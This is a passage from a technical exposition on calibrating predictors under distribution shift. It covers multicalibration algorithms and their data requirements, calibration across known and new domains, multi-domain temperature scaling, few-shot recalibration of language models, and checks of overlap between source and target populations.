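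Correcting one group can make the forecasts for another miscalibrated, so the algorithm may have to return to a group it has already corrected. Suppose that older women have a risk of 0.9, younger women and older men 0.5, and younger men 0.1, that all four are equally common, and that the family contains only women and older patients. Starting from 0.5 for everyone, the algorithm raises the forecast for women to 0.7, their average risk. The older patients with a forecast of 0.7 are now all women, whose risk is 0.9, so the algorithm raises their forecast to 0.9. Younger women are then the only women with a forecast of 0.7, and at the next audit the algorithm lowers it back to 0.5. The squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.23, 0.22 and finally 0.21. The final forecast is right for older women, although the family does not include them as a separate group. It is still 0.5 for younger men, who belong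 to neither group and whose risk is 0.1.

### How tolerances add up

When the algorithm stops, every slice has a violation below τ, but the definition limits the sum of the violations across a group's slices. With 20 forecast levels and τ = 0.001, that sum can approach 0.02, which means a calibration error of 0.4 for a group of mass 0.05. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues warn that if small violations are acceptable in every slice, a predictor can spread its cases over so many different forecasts that no slice is large enough to fail.

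Setting τ = α/L, where L is the number of levels, closes the loophole but raises the limit on the number of corrections by a factor of L². With 20 levels and α = 0.001, τ is 0.00005, and the algorithm could need up to 100 million corrections if it starts from a forecast of 0.5.

Correcting all the slices of a group at once is much cheaper. Suppose a group of mass γ has a calibration error above ε, so that its violations b_v add up to more than εγ in absolute value. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, correcting all of its slices lowers the squared error by

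Σ b_v²/m_v ≥ (Σ |b_v|)² / Σ m_v > (εγ)²/γ = ε²γ.

If every group in the family makes up at least 5% of the source, reducing the error to 0.02 on every group takes at most 0.25/(0.02² × 0.05) = 12,500 such corrections.

The finished predictor is the starting predictor plus the list of corrections, which the user applies in order to each new case. A short list therefore makes the predictor simple. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use this to prove that there is always a multicalibrated predictor not much more complicated than the rules defining the groups, even when η is too complicated to write down.

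### Why forecasts come in levels

An audit needs many cases in each slice, but a predictor that gives every patient a slightly different number puts only one case in each. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling cannot guarantee calibration on every distribution for the same reason. Gupta and colleagues prove that, even in the limit of infinite data, a method for recalibrating a finished predictor can give that guarantee only if its forecasts take at most countably many values (values that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on).

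Their proof applies Barber's argument about intervals for η(x) to scores instead of features. A method with the desired guarantee would produce forecasts such that, for 90% of new cases, the interval within ε of the forecast contains the share of positives at that score. When no two cases have the same score, the interval must then also contain the label 90% of the time. But an interval shorter than 1 contains at most one of 0 and 1, so if the labels are fair coin flips, it cannot contain the label more than half the time.

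Rounding the forecasts to a fixed set of levels avoids this. With levels 0.02 apart, rounding moves a forecast by at most 0.01. It also reduces the progress made by each correction of a whole group by up to a quarter, so the limit rises from 12,500 corrections to about 17,000. Coarser levels need less data but give cruder forecasts. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest spacing the levels by roughly the error the user is willing to accept.

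### How much data it takes

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) settles how the number of labelled source cases must grow as α shrinks. The table shows the rates for α = 0.01 without constants or logarithmic factors, so the values are useful mainly for comparing rows.

| Requirement | Cases needed | For α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration on the source only | 1/α² | 10,000 |
| Ten fixed groups, one forecast per cell | 2¹⁰/α² | 10 million |
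| A family that can grow as α shrinks, best possible method | 1/α³ | 1 million |
| The same family, original 2017 algorithm | 1/α⁷ | 100 trillion |

Calibration on the source is easy because a constant forecast achieves it. The third row comes from a hard example in which the only feature is a number with roughly 1/α possible values, and η rises with it. The paper constructs a small family of groups for which any multicalibrated predictor must get η nearly right at almost all of those values. Each value takes about 1/α² cases, so the total is about 1/α³. For a fixed list of groups, the second row becomes better when α is small enough, but with ten groups that means below about 0.001.

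The best known methods also use randomness, drawing each forecast from several possible ones, but the limit of 1/α³ applies to randomised predictors too. For forecasts of several linked quantities, where checking one depends on another, *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) finds higher exponents: 4 for two levels and 5 for three.

These rates are daunting for small groups, because the error on a small group is α/γ. Keeping the error to 0.02 on every group that makes up at least 5% of the source requires α = 0.001, which makes 1/α³ a billion. By comparison, a user who cares about only one group making up 5% of the source, and accepts a single forecast for everyone in it, can estimate its share of positives with a standard error of 0.02 from 625 of its members, or about 12,500 source cases.

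Adding groups, by contrast, requires little extra data, because the number of cases needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. Suppose patient records have 40 yes-or-no entries and the family contains every group defined by the values of four entries. The family then has about 1.5 million groups, but the logarithm is only about six times as large as for ten groups.

A plain audit takes a lot of computing time because it has to check all 1.5 million groups in every round. An alternative is to train a model to predict the error Y − f from the features. If the model succeeds even slightly, its predictions show where to correct the forecasts. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration is as hard as this kind of learning in general. Under common cryptographic assumptions, the computing time for some families of groups must grow as some power of the number of groups.

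Reusing the data is also risky because each correction changes the slices that the next audit checks, so a sample that has guided many corrections no longer gives an independent test. Drawing a fresh sample each time is safe but needs more data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues keep one sample and let the algorithm see it only through a filter, which returns "close enough" unless a forecast is clearly wrong, in which case it returns a slightly noisy figure. For an error of 0.1 on groups of mass at least 0.05, their formulas give about 28 million cases with the filter and 64 trillion for the simplest method without it, again leaving out constants and logarithms.

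### Estimating averages on unknown targets

Sometimes the user needs only one number about the target, such as the share of patients in a new district who have pneumonia. A natural estimate is the average forecast over the district's unlabelled patients. It is then enough for the average forecast in each group, taken over all forecast levels together, to match the group's share of positives. For the same error of 0.1 and minimum mass of 0.05, this weaker condition requires about 2,000 cases instead of 28 million.

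The usual way to estimate such an average is to weight the source labels by an estimated density ratio, which has to be done again for every new target. In 2022, Kim and colleagues proved that a single multicalibrated predictor can compete with this on many targets, including ones nobody had in mind during training, and called the property *universal adaptability*. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, extend the theorem, and its logic is easy to follow for yes-or-no labels. For any audited function h,

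E_Q[Y] − E_Q[f(X)] = E_P[h(Y − f)] + E_P[(w − h)Y] − E_P[(w − h)f].

The audit keeps the first term within α. The second term is the error the weighting method would make if it used h as its density ratio. The third is at most E_P|w − h|. So if the audited functions include a good approximation to w, the average forecast is nearly as accurate as the weighted estimate, and the user doesn't have to estimate w.

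Kim and colleagues tested the idea on two large American health surveys, NHANES and NHIS. Ye and Li, summarising those tests and their own earlier work on survival data, report that the multicalibrated predictors did as well as weighting, and often better, for both whole populations and subgroups.

The theorem concerns the difference between the base rate and the average forecast, and this difference is only a lower bound on the calibration error. In Afrin and Shihab's example of mistakes that cancel, the average forecast equals the base rate, but the calibration error is 1/2. An accurate estimate of how many patients are ill therefore doesn't mean that a patient with a forecast of 30% has a 30% risk.

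Ye and Li also have a result about calibration itself. To stay multicalibrated on a family of groups after a shift, the predictor must pass a source audit for every product of a possible density ratio and a group. For example, if the target might consist of pensioners and the user wants calibration for men there, the source audit has to include male pensioners. As in the bound above, the tolerance on the target grows with the distance between the true density ratio and the nearest one in the audit. They also cover the case where the source combines several populations.

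### Boosting and the cost in accuracy

Ye and Li study a version of the algorithm in which a regression method, such as a decision tree, proposes each correction. Building a predictor from many small corrections is called *boosting*. They show that the finished predictor is calibrated on combinations of the auditor's corrections, as well as on what the auditor can express in one step. The combinations add little for simple yes-or-no groups but a lot for trees, because sums of many small trees can approximate complicated density ratios.

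Their stopping rule is stricter for small groups than the plain definition because it divides each violation by the root mean square of the correction, which is √γ for a group of mass γ. The error of the average forecast in such a group is then at most a constant times α/√γ rather than α/γ. The constant depends on how close the auditor comes to finding the worst violation, since an auditor that finds only much smaller violations can stop while large errors remain.

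In Ye and Li's simulations with a numerical outcome, using more groups and finer levels improved calibration but could slightly increase squared error, particularly when the data were split into many small slices. When stopped at its best point, ordinary boosting, which is designed only to reduce squared error, was slightly more accurate than the multicalibrated version.

This is consistent with the proof that every correction reduces squared error, because the proof assumes that the algorithm knows each slice's true share of positives. In practice the algorithm has to estimate that share from a sample. With k cases and a true share of p, the estimate has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k. If the true share is 30% and the current forecast is off by 0.05, the correction helps on average only if 0.21/k is less than 0.05² = 0.0025, which takes more than 84 cases. In smaller slices the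 algorithm mostly fits noise. Ye and Li recommend stopping early, and in their simulations cross-validation (testing on parts of the data held back in turn) worked well for choosing when to stop.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration need not reduce accuracy much, but their bound is loose. For a tolerance of 0.02, it allows the squared error to be up to 0.12 higher than that of the best predictor in any collection the user chooses. That gap is large in the two-kinds example, where the squared error started at 0.25 and could not fall below 0.09.

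In the simulations, the auditor's success also depended heavily on the features available to it. When Ye and Li withheld the group-defining variables from the auditor and did not split the data by group, even tree-based corrections hardly reduced the groups' calibration errors. Tree-based auditors helped considerably on unlisted shifted targets with complicated boundaries, where constant and linear corrections did little.

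### Whether ordinary models need it

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine tabular, image and text datasets, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each. When a model was already well calibrated overall, the algorithms tended to improve its calibration on the groups very little.

The table gives calibration errors on the worst group in MEPS, a dataset with about 10,000 examples. The errors are computed with a smoothed measure that is insensitive to tiny differences between forecasts. The "game-based algorithm" is a later method that treats the predictor and the auditor as opponents. Isotonic regression is an ordinary recalibration method that ignores groups and replaces the forecasts with the best-fitting step function that never decreases.

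| Model | No correction | Original algorithm | Game-based algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

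The first three models were already well calibrated, and the corrections mostly made no difference or did harm. The other three improved under both multicalibration algorithms. The column for the original algorithm needs some caution because its results are identical for all six models, including the accuracy of 83.5%. This could happen if the best setting reserved all the training data for the corrections, so that the starting model had no effect on the results. In that case, the column shows how well the algorithm builds a predictor from scratch rather than how well it corrects an existing one.

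On most of the other tabular datasets, the gains for well-calibrated models were between 0 and 0.01. The exception was HMDA, a dataset of mortgage applications, where the worst group's error fell by 0.03 to 0.05. The neural network's accuracy also fell there by about 2%, because the data held back for the corrections could not be used for training.

Models for images and text had more room for improvement. The original algorithm reduced the worst group's error from 0.07 to 0.02 for a model that detects tumours in lymph node images, and from 0.094 to 0.047 for one that classifies product reviews. For a model that detects toxic comments, it reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression reduced it to 0.032 without using any information about the groups.

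The step bound helps explain why a well-trained model may have little left to correct. If a group of mass γ has a calibration error of ε, correcting it lowers the squared error by at least ε²γ. A model whose squared error can barely be lowered further therefore cannot be badly miscalibrated on a large group, but the guarantee is weaker for small groups. If no correction could lower the squared error by more than 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.014 on a group that makes up half the source, but it can be as high as 0.045 on a group of mass 0.05.

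So a model with "no need for post-processing" can still have sizeable errors on some groups. The random forest on MEPS had a smoothed calibration error of 0.021 overall and 0.083 on its worst group. On a target consisting of that group, we should expect an error closer to 0.083, though some of the difference is probably noise, since the worst of many small groups will look bad by chance in a dataset of this size. Hansen and colleagues also tested only groups they had defined in advance, so we can't tell from their results how the models would do on other targets.

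There is little later evidence. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* reuses the groups and model types from this study but trains with indirect labels, so it is not a replication. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) supports the finding that ordinary recalibration can help with groups, using a different measure of error, but shows that the choice of method matters. In two of its comparisons, isotonic regression reduced the multicalibration error from about 0.046 to between 0.032 and 0.035, while Platt scaling raised it to about 0.4. Platt scaling also ruined calibration on the whole population, so an overall check would have caught the problem. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying isotonic regression first and using a multicalibration algorithm only if the worst group's error is still too high, because a single search for good settings can take hours and many settings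 bring no improvement.

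## Using several known domains or a few examples from the target

Source data often record where each case came from, such as the hospital that treated a patient or the school subject of an exam question. We call the cases that share an origin a *domain*. Unlike groups defined by the features, domains may differ in η. Patients with identical records may have different risks at two hospitals, for example because one hospital serves a town with more smokers and neither records smoking. But the labelled cases from each domain show how the label depends on the features there, which helps when the target is one of the known domains or a new mixture of them. With a further assumption, these cases can also help with a new domain.

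### Known domains and their mixtures

If the target is a known domain, calibrating the predictor on that domain's labelled cases is enough. The source and target distributions are then the same, so only sampling error remains.

Now suppose that the target mixes the domains in new proportions. Write P_k for the distribution of domain k and π_k for its share of the target, so that Q = Σ_k π_k P_k. If the predictor f is calibrated in every domain, then for every forecast p,

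E_Q[(Y − p) 1{f(X) = p}] = Σ_k π_k E_{P_k}[(Y − p) 1{f(X) = p}] = 0.

Every term in the sum is zero because the positives among each domain's cases with forecast p already match the forecast. The predictor is therefore calibrated on the target whatever the proportions are, and the user doesn't need to know them. The derivation never mentions η, so η may differ between domains. If the calibration is only approximate, taking absolute values and adding up over all forecasts gives

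CE_Q(f) ≤ Σ_k π_k CE_{P_k}(f).

The calibration error on a mixture of domains is at most the average of the domains' errors, weighted by each domain's share of the mixture. If three hospitals have errors of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, no mixture of their patients has an error above 0.04. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) also note in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* that a model calibrated on each domain is calibrated on any mixture of them.

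Calibration on the pooled source domains does not guarantee calibration on the target. Suppose that when a model is 80% confident, it is right 70% of the time in maths and 90% of the time in history. With equal numbers of such answers from each subject, the model looks perfectly calibrated, but on a target with only maths questions it is overconfident by 10 percentage points.

It may be impossible for a predictor to be calibrated in every domain unless it takes the domain as an input. Suppose two hospitals' patients have the same distribution of features, but 20% are ill at one hospital and 30% at the other. Any predictor that uses only these features then has a calibration error of at least 0.05, half the difference between the base rates, in at least one hospital. A predictor that also takes the hospital's name as an input can be recalibrated separately for each known hospital, but this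 does not solve the problem for new ones.

### New domains and invariance

A new domain could differ from the known ones in any way, so the user needs an assumption about how it differs. In practice, errors on new domains can be large. Dong and colleagues recalibrated a digit classifier on two image collections and found an error of 1.5 percentage points on those two, but 16.2 points on a third. *RoboJev* (2026) presents a model that judges from images whether a robot has completed its task. Its calibration error was 0.032 on a familiar type of robot and 0.148 in unseen domains, where its forecasts were often too low.

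Wald and colleagues propose looking for predictors they call *invariant*. A predictor is invariant if the share of positives among cases with a given forecast is the same in every known domain where that forecast occurs. A predictor that is calibrated in every domain is invariant, because each share equals the forecast. An invariant predictor can be made calibrated in every domain by replacing each forecast with the common share of positives, which doesn't raise its squared error in any domain.

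They test this idea on a problem with two yes-or-no features, restated here with X-rays and illustrative numbers. At every hospital, half the patients have lung cancer, and a shadow appears on the X-rays of 75% of the ill patients and 25% of the others. Technicians also mark some X-rays. At hospital 1 they mark 90% of the ill patients' X-rays and 10% of the others, and at hospital 2 they mark 80% and 20%. At a new hospital with a different convention, they mark 10% and 90%. The table gives the calibration errors of three predictors.

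| Predictor | Hospitals 1 and 2 pooled | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts 0.85 with a mark, 0.15 without | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Forecasts 0.75 with a shadow, 0.25 without | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always forecasts 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last two predictors are calibrated at both known hospitals. With any other way of using the shadow and the mark, some forecast corresponds to a different outcome rate at each hospital. Requiring calibration in every known domain therefore rules out using the mark, and choosing the more accurate of the remaining predictors means using the shadow. But many users would accept the first predictor's error of 0.05 at the known hospitals, and its error at the new hospital is 15 times as large. If the known hospitals had used marks in nearly the same way, the error there would have been even smaller and the problem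 harder to notice.

Wald and colleagues prove a general result for predictors that pass a weighted sum of the features through a fixed curve. In their model, the features follow bell curves within each label. Some features are stable, and others are related to the label differently in each domain. Suppose there is one unstable feature, with weight u. In domain k, let m_k be the difference between its averages for positive and negative cases, and v_k its variance within each label. Calibration in every domain requires the ratio

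(a + u m_k) / (b + u² v_k)

to be the same for every k, where a and b are the corresponding contributions of the stable features. Unless u = 0, the points (v_k, m_k) must then all lie on one straight line. Two domains can easily satisfy this condition, but three will do so only by coincidence.

If there are d unstable features, any such predictor that is calibrated in more than 2d domains must, except in coincidental cases, give every unstable feature a weight of zero. It therefore stays calibrated in every new domain that the model allows. For 50 unstable features, 101 domains are enough.

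The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the domain does not affect the label directly and that there are no hidden variables. In the bell-curve model, the base rate is therefore the same everywhere. Suppose instead that only 10% of patients at a new hospital have lung cancer, and that shadows are as common as before among patients with the disease and among those without it. The shadow predictor's average forecast there is 0.4, so its calibration error is 0.3, although it was perfectly calibrated at both known hospitals. With unlabelled X-rays from the new hospital, the user could fix this using the correction for label shift. The theorem also assumes exact calibration and unlimited data, and Wald and colleagues describe it as a motivation for their methods, not a full justification.

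Their main method, CLOvE, penalizes miscalibration in each domain during training. In their 2021 experiments, it raised a tumour-detection model's accuracy at an unseen hospital from 66.7% to 75.8%. For a model that identifies land use from satellite images, it raised accuracy in the worst unseen region from 32.6% to 44.2%. These figures are evidence that the penalty discourages reliance on unstable features, but they don't measure calibration on the new domain.

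Wald and colleagues also suggested a simpler approach, choosing the model with the lowest average calibration error on the known domains from among those that are sufficiently accurate. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, applied a similar rule to versions of a model saved during training. The accuracy requirement was essential. On OfficeHome, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, choosing by calibration error alone selected the version from before training in 94.4% of runs, and average accuracy on the target was 2.55%. An untrained network presumably has low calibration error because it gives every category a similar low probability and is right about that often.

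Liu and colleagues then considered only versions within half a percentage point of the best source accuracy, and ranked these by a combination of calibration error and another measure of forecast quality. Compared with choosing the most accurate version, this reduced the target's calibration error from 2.77 to 2.48 on OfficeHome and from 9.10 to 8.90 on photographs of wild animals. Their measure uses squared gaps, so these are not percentage points. The improvement is small, but the method needs only labelled source data. They also prove that if two versions ever give different answers, no rule based only on source data can pick the more accurate one on every target.

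Making a model too invariant can also reduce its accuracy on the target. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) varied the strength of a related penalty, which makes the network's internal features similar across domains within each label. Target accuracy was highest at a moderate strength and collapsed when the penalty was very strong.

### Multi-domain temperature scaling

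Another approach keeps the predictor and learns how its correction should vary across domains. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (Yu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) starts from ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, at five levels of severity. Each combination of damage and severity is a domain, and the undamaged photographs bring the total to 76. For classifiers with many categories, the forecast is the network's confidence in the category it chooses, and the label is whether that choice is right.

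When Yu and colleagues fitted a single temperature to the pooled domains, the network was well calibrated on the pool but much worse on individual domains. Their method fits a different temperature for each image:

1. For each known domain, find the temperature that works best on its labelled images.
2. Attach that temperature to every image in the domain, and fit a linear regression that predicts it from the network's internal features, the numbers it computes just before its final layer.
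3. For a new image, predict a temperature from its internal features and use it to adjust the confidence.

The network's predicted category stays the same, and the user doesn't need to know which domain a new image comes from. If heavily damaged images need a higher temperature and the damage shows in the internal features, the regression can predict a higher temperature for those images, which lowers the network's confidence.

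The table gives the average calibration error per domain, in percentage points. The cell images come from different laboratory experiments, and the landmark photographs from different contributors. The model is ResNeXt-50 for the cell images and ResNet-50 for the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Domains | No recalibration | One temperature | Predicted temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Known | 7.36 | 5.80 | 3.84 |
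| ImageNet-C | New | 6.87 | 5.70 | 4.55 |
| Cells | Known | 25.30 | 9.39 | 3.13 |
| Cells | New | 20.71 | 11.80 | 5.07 |
| Landmarks | Known | 12.56 | 11.61 | 9.90 |
| Landmarks | New | 11.36 | 10.75 | 9.76 |

The method helped on new domains in all three datasets, most of all on the cells. In each dataset, it improved more than half of the new domains and made the others slightly worse. In ImageNet-C, the known domains were the undamaged images and those with the lowest and highest severity of damage. The new domains had the same kinds of damage at the three levels in between, so the regression only had to interpolate between familiar cases and was not tested on an unfamiliar kind of damage. The gain also depended on the network. For ViT-Base, a more recent design, the error on the new domains fell only from 4.01 with one temperature to 3.86 with the method.

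Yu and colleagues bound the error of the correction on a new domain, measured against the best correction for that domain. The bound is the sum of the error on the known domains, half the distance between the new domain's features and those of the closest mixture of known domains, and a term that is small only if a single correction works well on both the new domain and that mixture. Unlabelled images can help estimate the distance. The last term depends on the new domain's labels, so the user has to assume it is small.

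In *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021) had already tried a similar method that explicitly assumes covariate shift and overlap. They sorted images from several domains into clusters, fitted a temperature to each cluster, and gave each new image the temperature of the nearest cluster. On OfficeHome, the calibration error was 8.86 percentage points lower than with methods designed for a single source and unlabelled target images. Their method used no target images, but it did have labelled images from additional domains.

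More recent evidence about language models supports the idea that a correction transfers between domains that need similar corrections. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found that when a model was miscalibrated in a similar way on two datasets, a correction learned on one worked nearly as well on the other as a correction learned there. Sometimes it worked better, because a correction fitted to a dataset with only a slight bias is unreliable, whereas a dataset with a stronger bias in the same direction gives a clearer signal. But finding out whether two datasets share a bias requires labels from both.

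### Recalibrating from a few unlabelled examples

In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) use a small sample of questions from the target to work out which correction the target needs. They study MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The language model LLaMA-65B had a lower calibration error on all subjects together than on most of the individual subjects. In an example with five subjects, a model's error was 0.02 on the combination and 250% higher on virology. Overconfidence in some subjects cancelled underconfidence in others. Some of the difference may be noise, since each subject has few questions, but the same pattern appeared on XNLI, a larger dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

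A few unlabelled questions from the target can help correct a model's confidence. Suppose, as before, that when the model is 80% confident, it is right on 70% of maths questions and 90% of history questions. If four fifths of its 80%-confident answers in the target are about maths, its confidence in those answers should be corrected from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.74. The user can get the two accuracies from the labelled source data and only has to learn the proportions, which are often clear from the questions themselves.

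Li and colleagues train a second language model to make this inference. For each of 20,000 training examples, they choose some subjects at random and mix them in random proportions, such as 80% biology and 20% history. From the labelled questions in this mixture, or *slice*, they calculate how often the first model is right when its confidence exceeds each of several thresholds. The second model sees 20 questions from the slice, without answers, and learns to predict these accuracies. The training penalises overestimates five times as heavily as underestimates.

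The predicted accuracies above two thresholds give the accuracy between them. Suppose 50 answers have a confidence above 0.8, and the second model predicts that 80% of them, or 40, are right. Of those 50 answers, 20 have a confidence above 0.9, and the model predicts that 95% of these, or 19, are right. That leaves 21 right answers among the 30 with a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, so the corrected confidence for those 30 is 0.7.

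The table gives the average calibration error over 2,000 test slices. The last column uses the correct accuracies for each slice, which takes many labels.

| Model and dataset | No recalibration | One temperature for all subjects | Temperature from 20 labelled questions | Few-shot recalibration | Correct accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM2-Large, MMLU | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.009 |
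| LLaMA-65B, MMLU | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.120 | 0.074 | 0.016 |
| PaLM2-Large, XNLI | 0.059 | 0.057 | 0.094 | 0.045 | 0.011 |

Fitting a temperature to 20 labelled questions made calibration worse, because 20 labels are too few. Few-shot recalibration improved it by using the same questions without labels, together with what the second model had learned from the other slices. But on MMLU it removed only less than a fifth of the avoidable error for PaLM2-Large and a little over a third for LLaMA-65B. These models date from 2023 and are far behind current ones, so the figures are useful for comparing the method with its alternatives at the time but don't measure how well calibrated language models are now.

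The method assumes that the target is a mixture of known domains, or close to one, and that a few questions are enough to identify the mixture. It also assumes that, within each subject, the first model is as reliable on the target's questions as it was on the source's. If a user asks only maths questions that the model has previously got wrong, the 20 examples may look like ordinary maths, and the predicted accuracy will be too high. Such a target is a latent subpopulation of the maths questions, and knowing the subject does not remove the error from selecting cases by label.

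Li and colleagues also tested the second model on domains it had never seen, but only on XNLI and without reporting calibration error. They used it to choose a confidence threshold above which at least 90% of the answers would be right. The chosen threshold met this target on 74% of the slices, compared with 63% for a single threshold based on the pooled source. Each XNLI domain combines one of 10 genres with one of 15 languages, and the test held out 10 of the 150 combinations. Every genre therefore still appeared in the training data in another language, so these domains were more familiar than a new school subject would be.

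### Groups that depend on the label

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, connect calibration across domains with multicalibration. They replace groups defined by the features with functions h(x, y) that may also depend on the label, and require

E_P[h(X, Y)(Y − v) | f(X) = v] = 0

for every forecast v and every function h in the chosen family. If h is the density ratio w between the target and the source, now comparing whole cases, this becomes ordinary calibration on the target:

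E_P[w(X, Y)(Y − v) 1{f(X) = v}] = E_Q[(Y − v) 1{f(X) = v}] = 0.

Under covariate shift, w depends only on the features, but this equation does not require that. A predictor that satisfies the condition for w is calibrated on the target even if η has changed.

The approximate version of the condition allows the left side to differ from zero, as long as its average square over the forecasts is at most α. The calibration error on the target is then at most √α, or 0.01 when α = 0.0001, because an average absolute value never exceeds the square root of the average square. Wu and colleagues' own theorem concerns squared error. If the family contains the density ratio of every possible target, replacing the forecasts with any function of them lowers the squared error on each target by at most 2√α, or 0.02 in this example. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the forecasts are informative, since a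 different predictor might separate cases that this one treats alike.

When the family consists of the density ratios between each known domain and the pooled source, the condition amounts to calibration in every domain. Wu and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to invariance, and they extend Wald and colleagues' result to predictors that are only approximately calibrated or invariant. A family can also include targets not observed as separate domains. For example, one of Wu and colleagues' families gives extra weight to cases on which an earlier model made large errors, because these may belong to a minority group that the data does not record.

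But a larger family may leave no predictor that satisfies the condition. η always satisfies it when the groups are defined by the features, but may not when they depend on the label. Suppose the family includes the constant function 1, which requires calibration on the source, and h(x, y) = y, which requires calibration on a target made up of the source's positive cases. The predictor must forecast 1 for every case in that target, because all of them are positive. Calibration on the source then requires every case with a forecast of 1 to be positive. The predictor must therefore separate positive from negative cases without error, which is impossible unless the features determine the label.

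Wu and colleagues also describe which families a given predictor can satisfy. A predictor that meets the condition for two functions also meets it for their sum and for any multiple of either, which generalises the derivation for mixtures. The family's size depends on the predictor, and using more features can make calibration fail under some shifts. Forecasting η uses all the features and stays calibrated under every covariate shift, but may fail when η changes. Always forecasting the base rate uses none of them and stays calibrated under every shift that leaves the base rate unchanged. The shadow predictor, which uses only some of the features, stays calibrated however the technicians change their marks, because it gives up the information in them.

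If several source domains differ from the target only in the distribution of the features, η is the same everywhere and a suitable predictor always exists. Ye and Li prove a guarantee for this case, but for forecasts of quantiles instead of probabilities. They assume that the density ratio between the target and each source domain is proportional to a function in the audited family, and show that the error on the target is then below α divided by the smallest average of these functions.

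Wu and colleagues' algorithm searches for a predictor by repeating two steps. It first takes all cases with the same forecast and fits the functions h to their labels. The fitted values depend on the labels, which a predictor cannot use, so the algorithm then trains the predictor to reproduce the fitted values from the features alone. If the process converges, the resulting predictor approximately satisfies the condition, but Wu and colleagues prove convergence only for special cases, such as one with normally distributed data. If the family includes h(x, y) = y, the algorithm returns the original predictor unchanged.

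Their 2024 experiments measure the accuracy of numerical predictions, not calibration. For American incomes, with occupations as domains, the new method's typical error was 0.428, compared with 0.455 for CLOvE and 0.487 for ordinary training. A model trained on labelled target data reached 0.332. For poverty estimated from satellite images, the correlation with the true values was 0.50 for the new method, 0.46 for CLOvE and 0.48 for ordinary training. The reported uncertainties on this task were between 0.06 and 0.09, so the differences on it are too small to show which method is better.

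## Testing the assumption and the calibration before use

Before collecting target labels, a user can test an assumption on unlabelled target cases, which can sometimes show that it is false but cannot show that it is true. The user can also use labelled source cases to measure how the predictor performs on subpopulations that the source contains. Checking whether the predictor is calibrated on the target itself requires target labels.

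### Checking overlap without labels

The classifier that estimates density ratios learns to predict which population each case came from, so it also tests overlap. The usual measure of its success is the AUROC, the chance that a random target case gets a higher score than a random source case, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 if the classifier cannot separate the populations and 1 if it separates them perfectly. In the two clinics, pensioners make up 60% of target patients and 20% of source patients, so a classifier that uses only whether a patient is a pensioner has an AUROC of 0.7.

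An AUROC near 1 means that the two populations hardly overlap in the features the classifier uses. The user has to compute it on held-out cases, because a classifier with more features than training cases can separate those cases perfectly even if both samples come from the same population.

Perfect separation can also have a harmless cause. If the target hospital's scanner prints a logo on every X-ray, the logo alone identifies the hospital. Leaving it out of the features may restore overlap, but the user must then assume that the logo adds no information about the risk once the rest of the X-ray is known.

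The second diagnostic is the *effective sample size* of the weights,

(Σ w)² / Σ w².

For the 100 source patients in the two-clinic example, the effective sample size is 100²/200 = 50, which matches the earlier estimate that weighting loses half the sample. A very low value means that a few source cases have most of the weight.

A high effective sample size can be misleading. Suppose all 100 source patients are under 60 and all target patients are over 60. The classifier might give every source patient a 1% chance of coming from the target, which makes every weight about 0.01. Because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is 100, the maximum, although no source patient resembles a target patient. The average of the true density ratio over the source equals the share of the target that overlaps with the source, so it should be 1 if the source covers the whole target. Here the average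 weight is about 0.01, which reveals the problem. Rescaling the weights to average 1, as is common, would hide it.

Density ratios can also show that a claimed mass for the target is too large. If smokers make up 5% of the source and 30% of the target, they are six times as common in the target, so the target's mass can be at most 1/6. But the features give only an upper limit. In the pneumonia example, coughing is about 1.44 times as common in January as in August, which allows a mass of up to 0.7, but if the change is a label shift, the actual mass is 0.02.

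No such check can confirm that η is unchanged, since the same features can come with different labels. The table lists four ways an assumption can fail and the signs of each.

| Failure | Sign without target labels | Sign with target labels |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | The classifier separates the populations on new cases, or the weights average far below 1 before rescaling | An unexpected share of positives among cases unlike any in the source |
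| Changed η | Usually none | A different share of positives among cases with the same features |
| Subpopulation smaller than assumed | Some kind of case is more than 1/γ times as common in the target, or the effective sample size is very low | A calibration error above the bound for the assumed γ |
| Subpopulation outside the audited family | The estimated density ratio is far from every combination of the audited groups | Miscalibration although every audited group passed |

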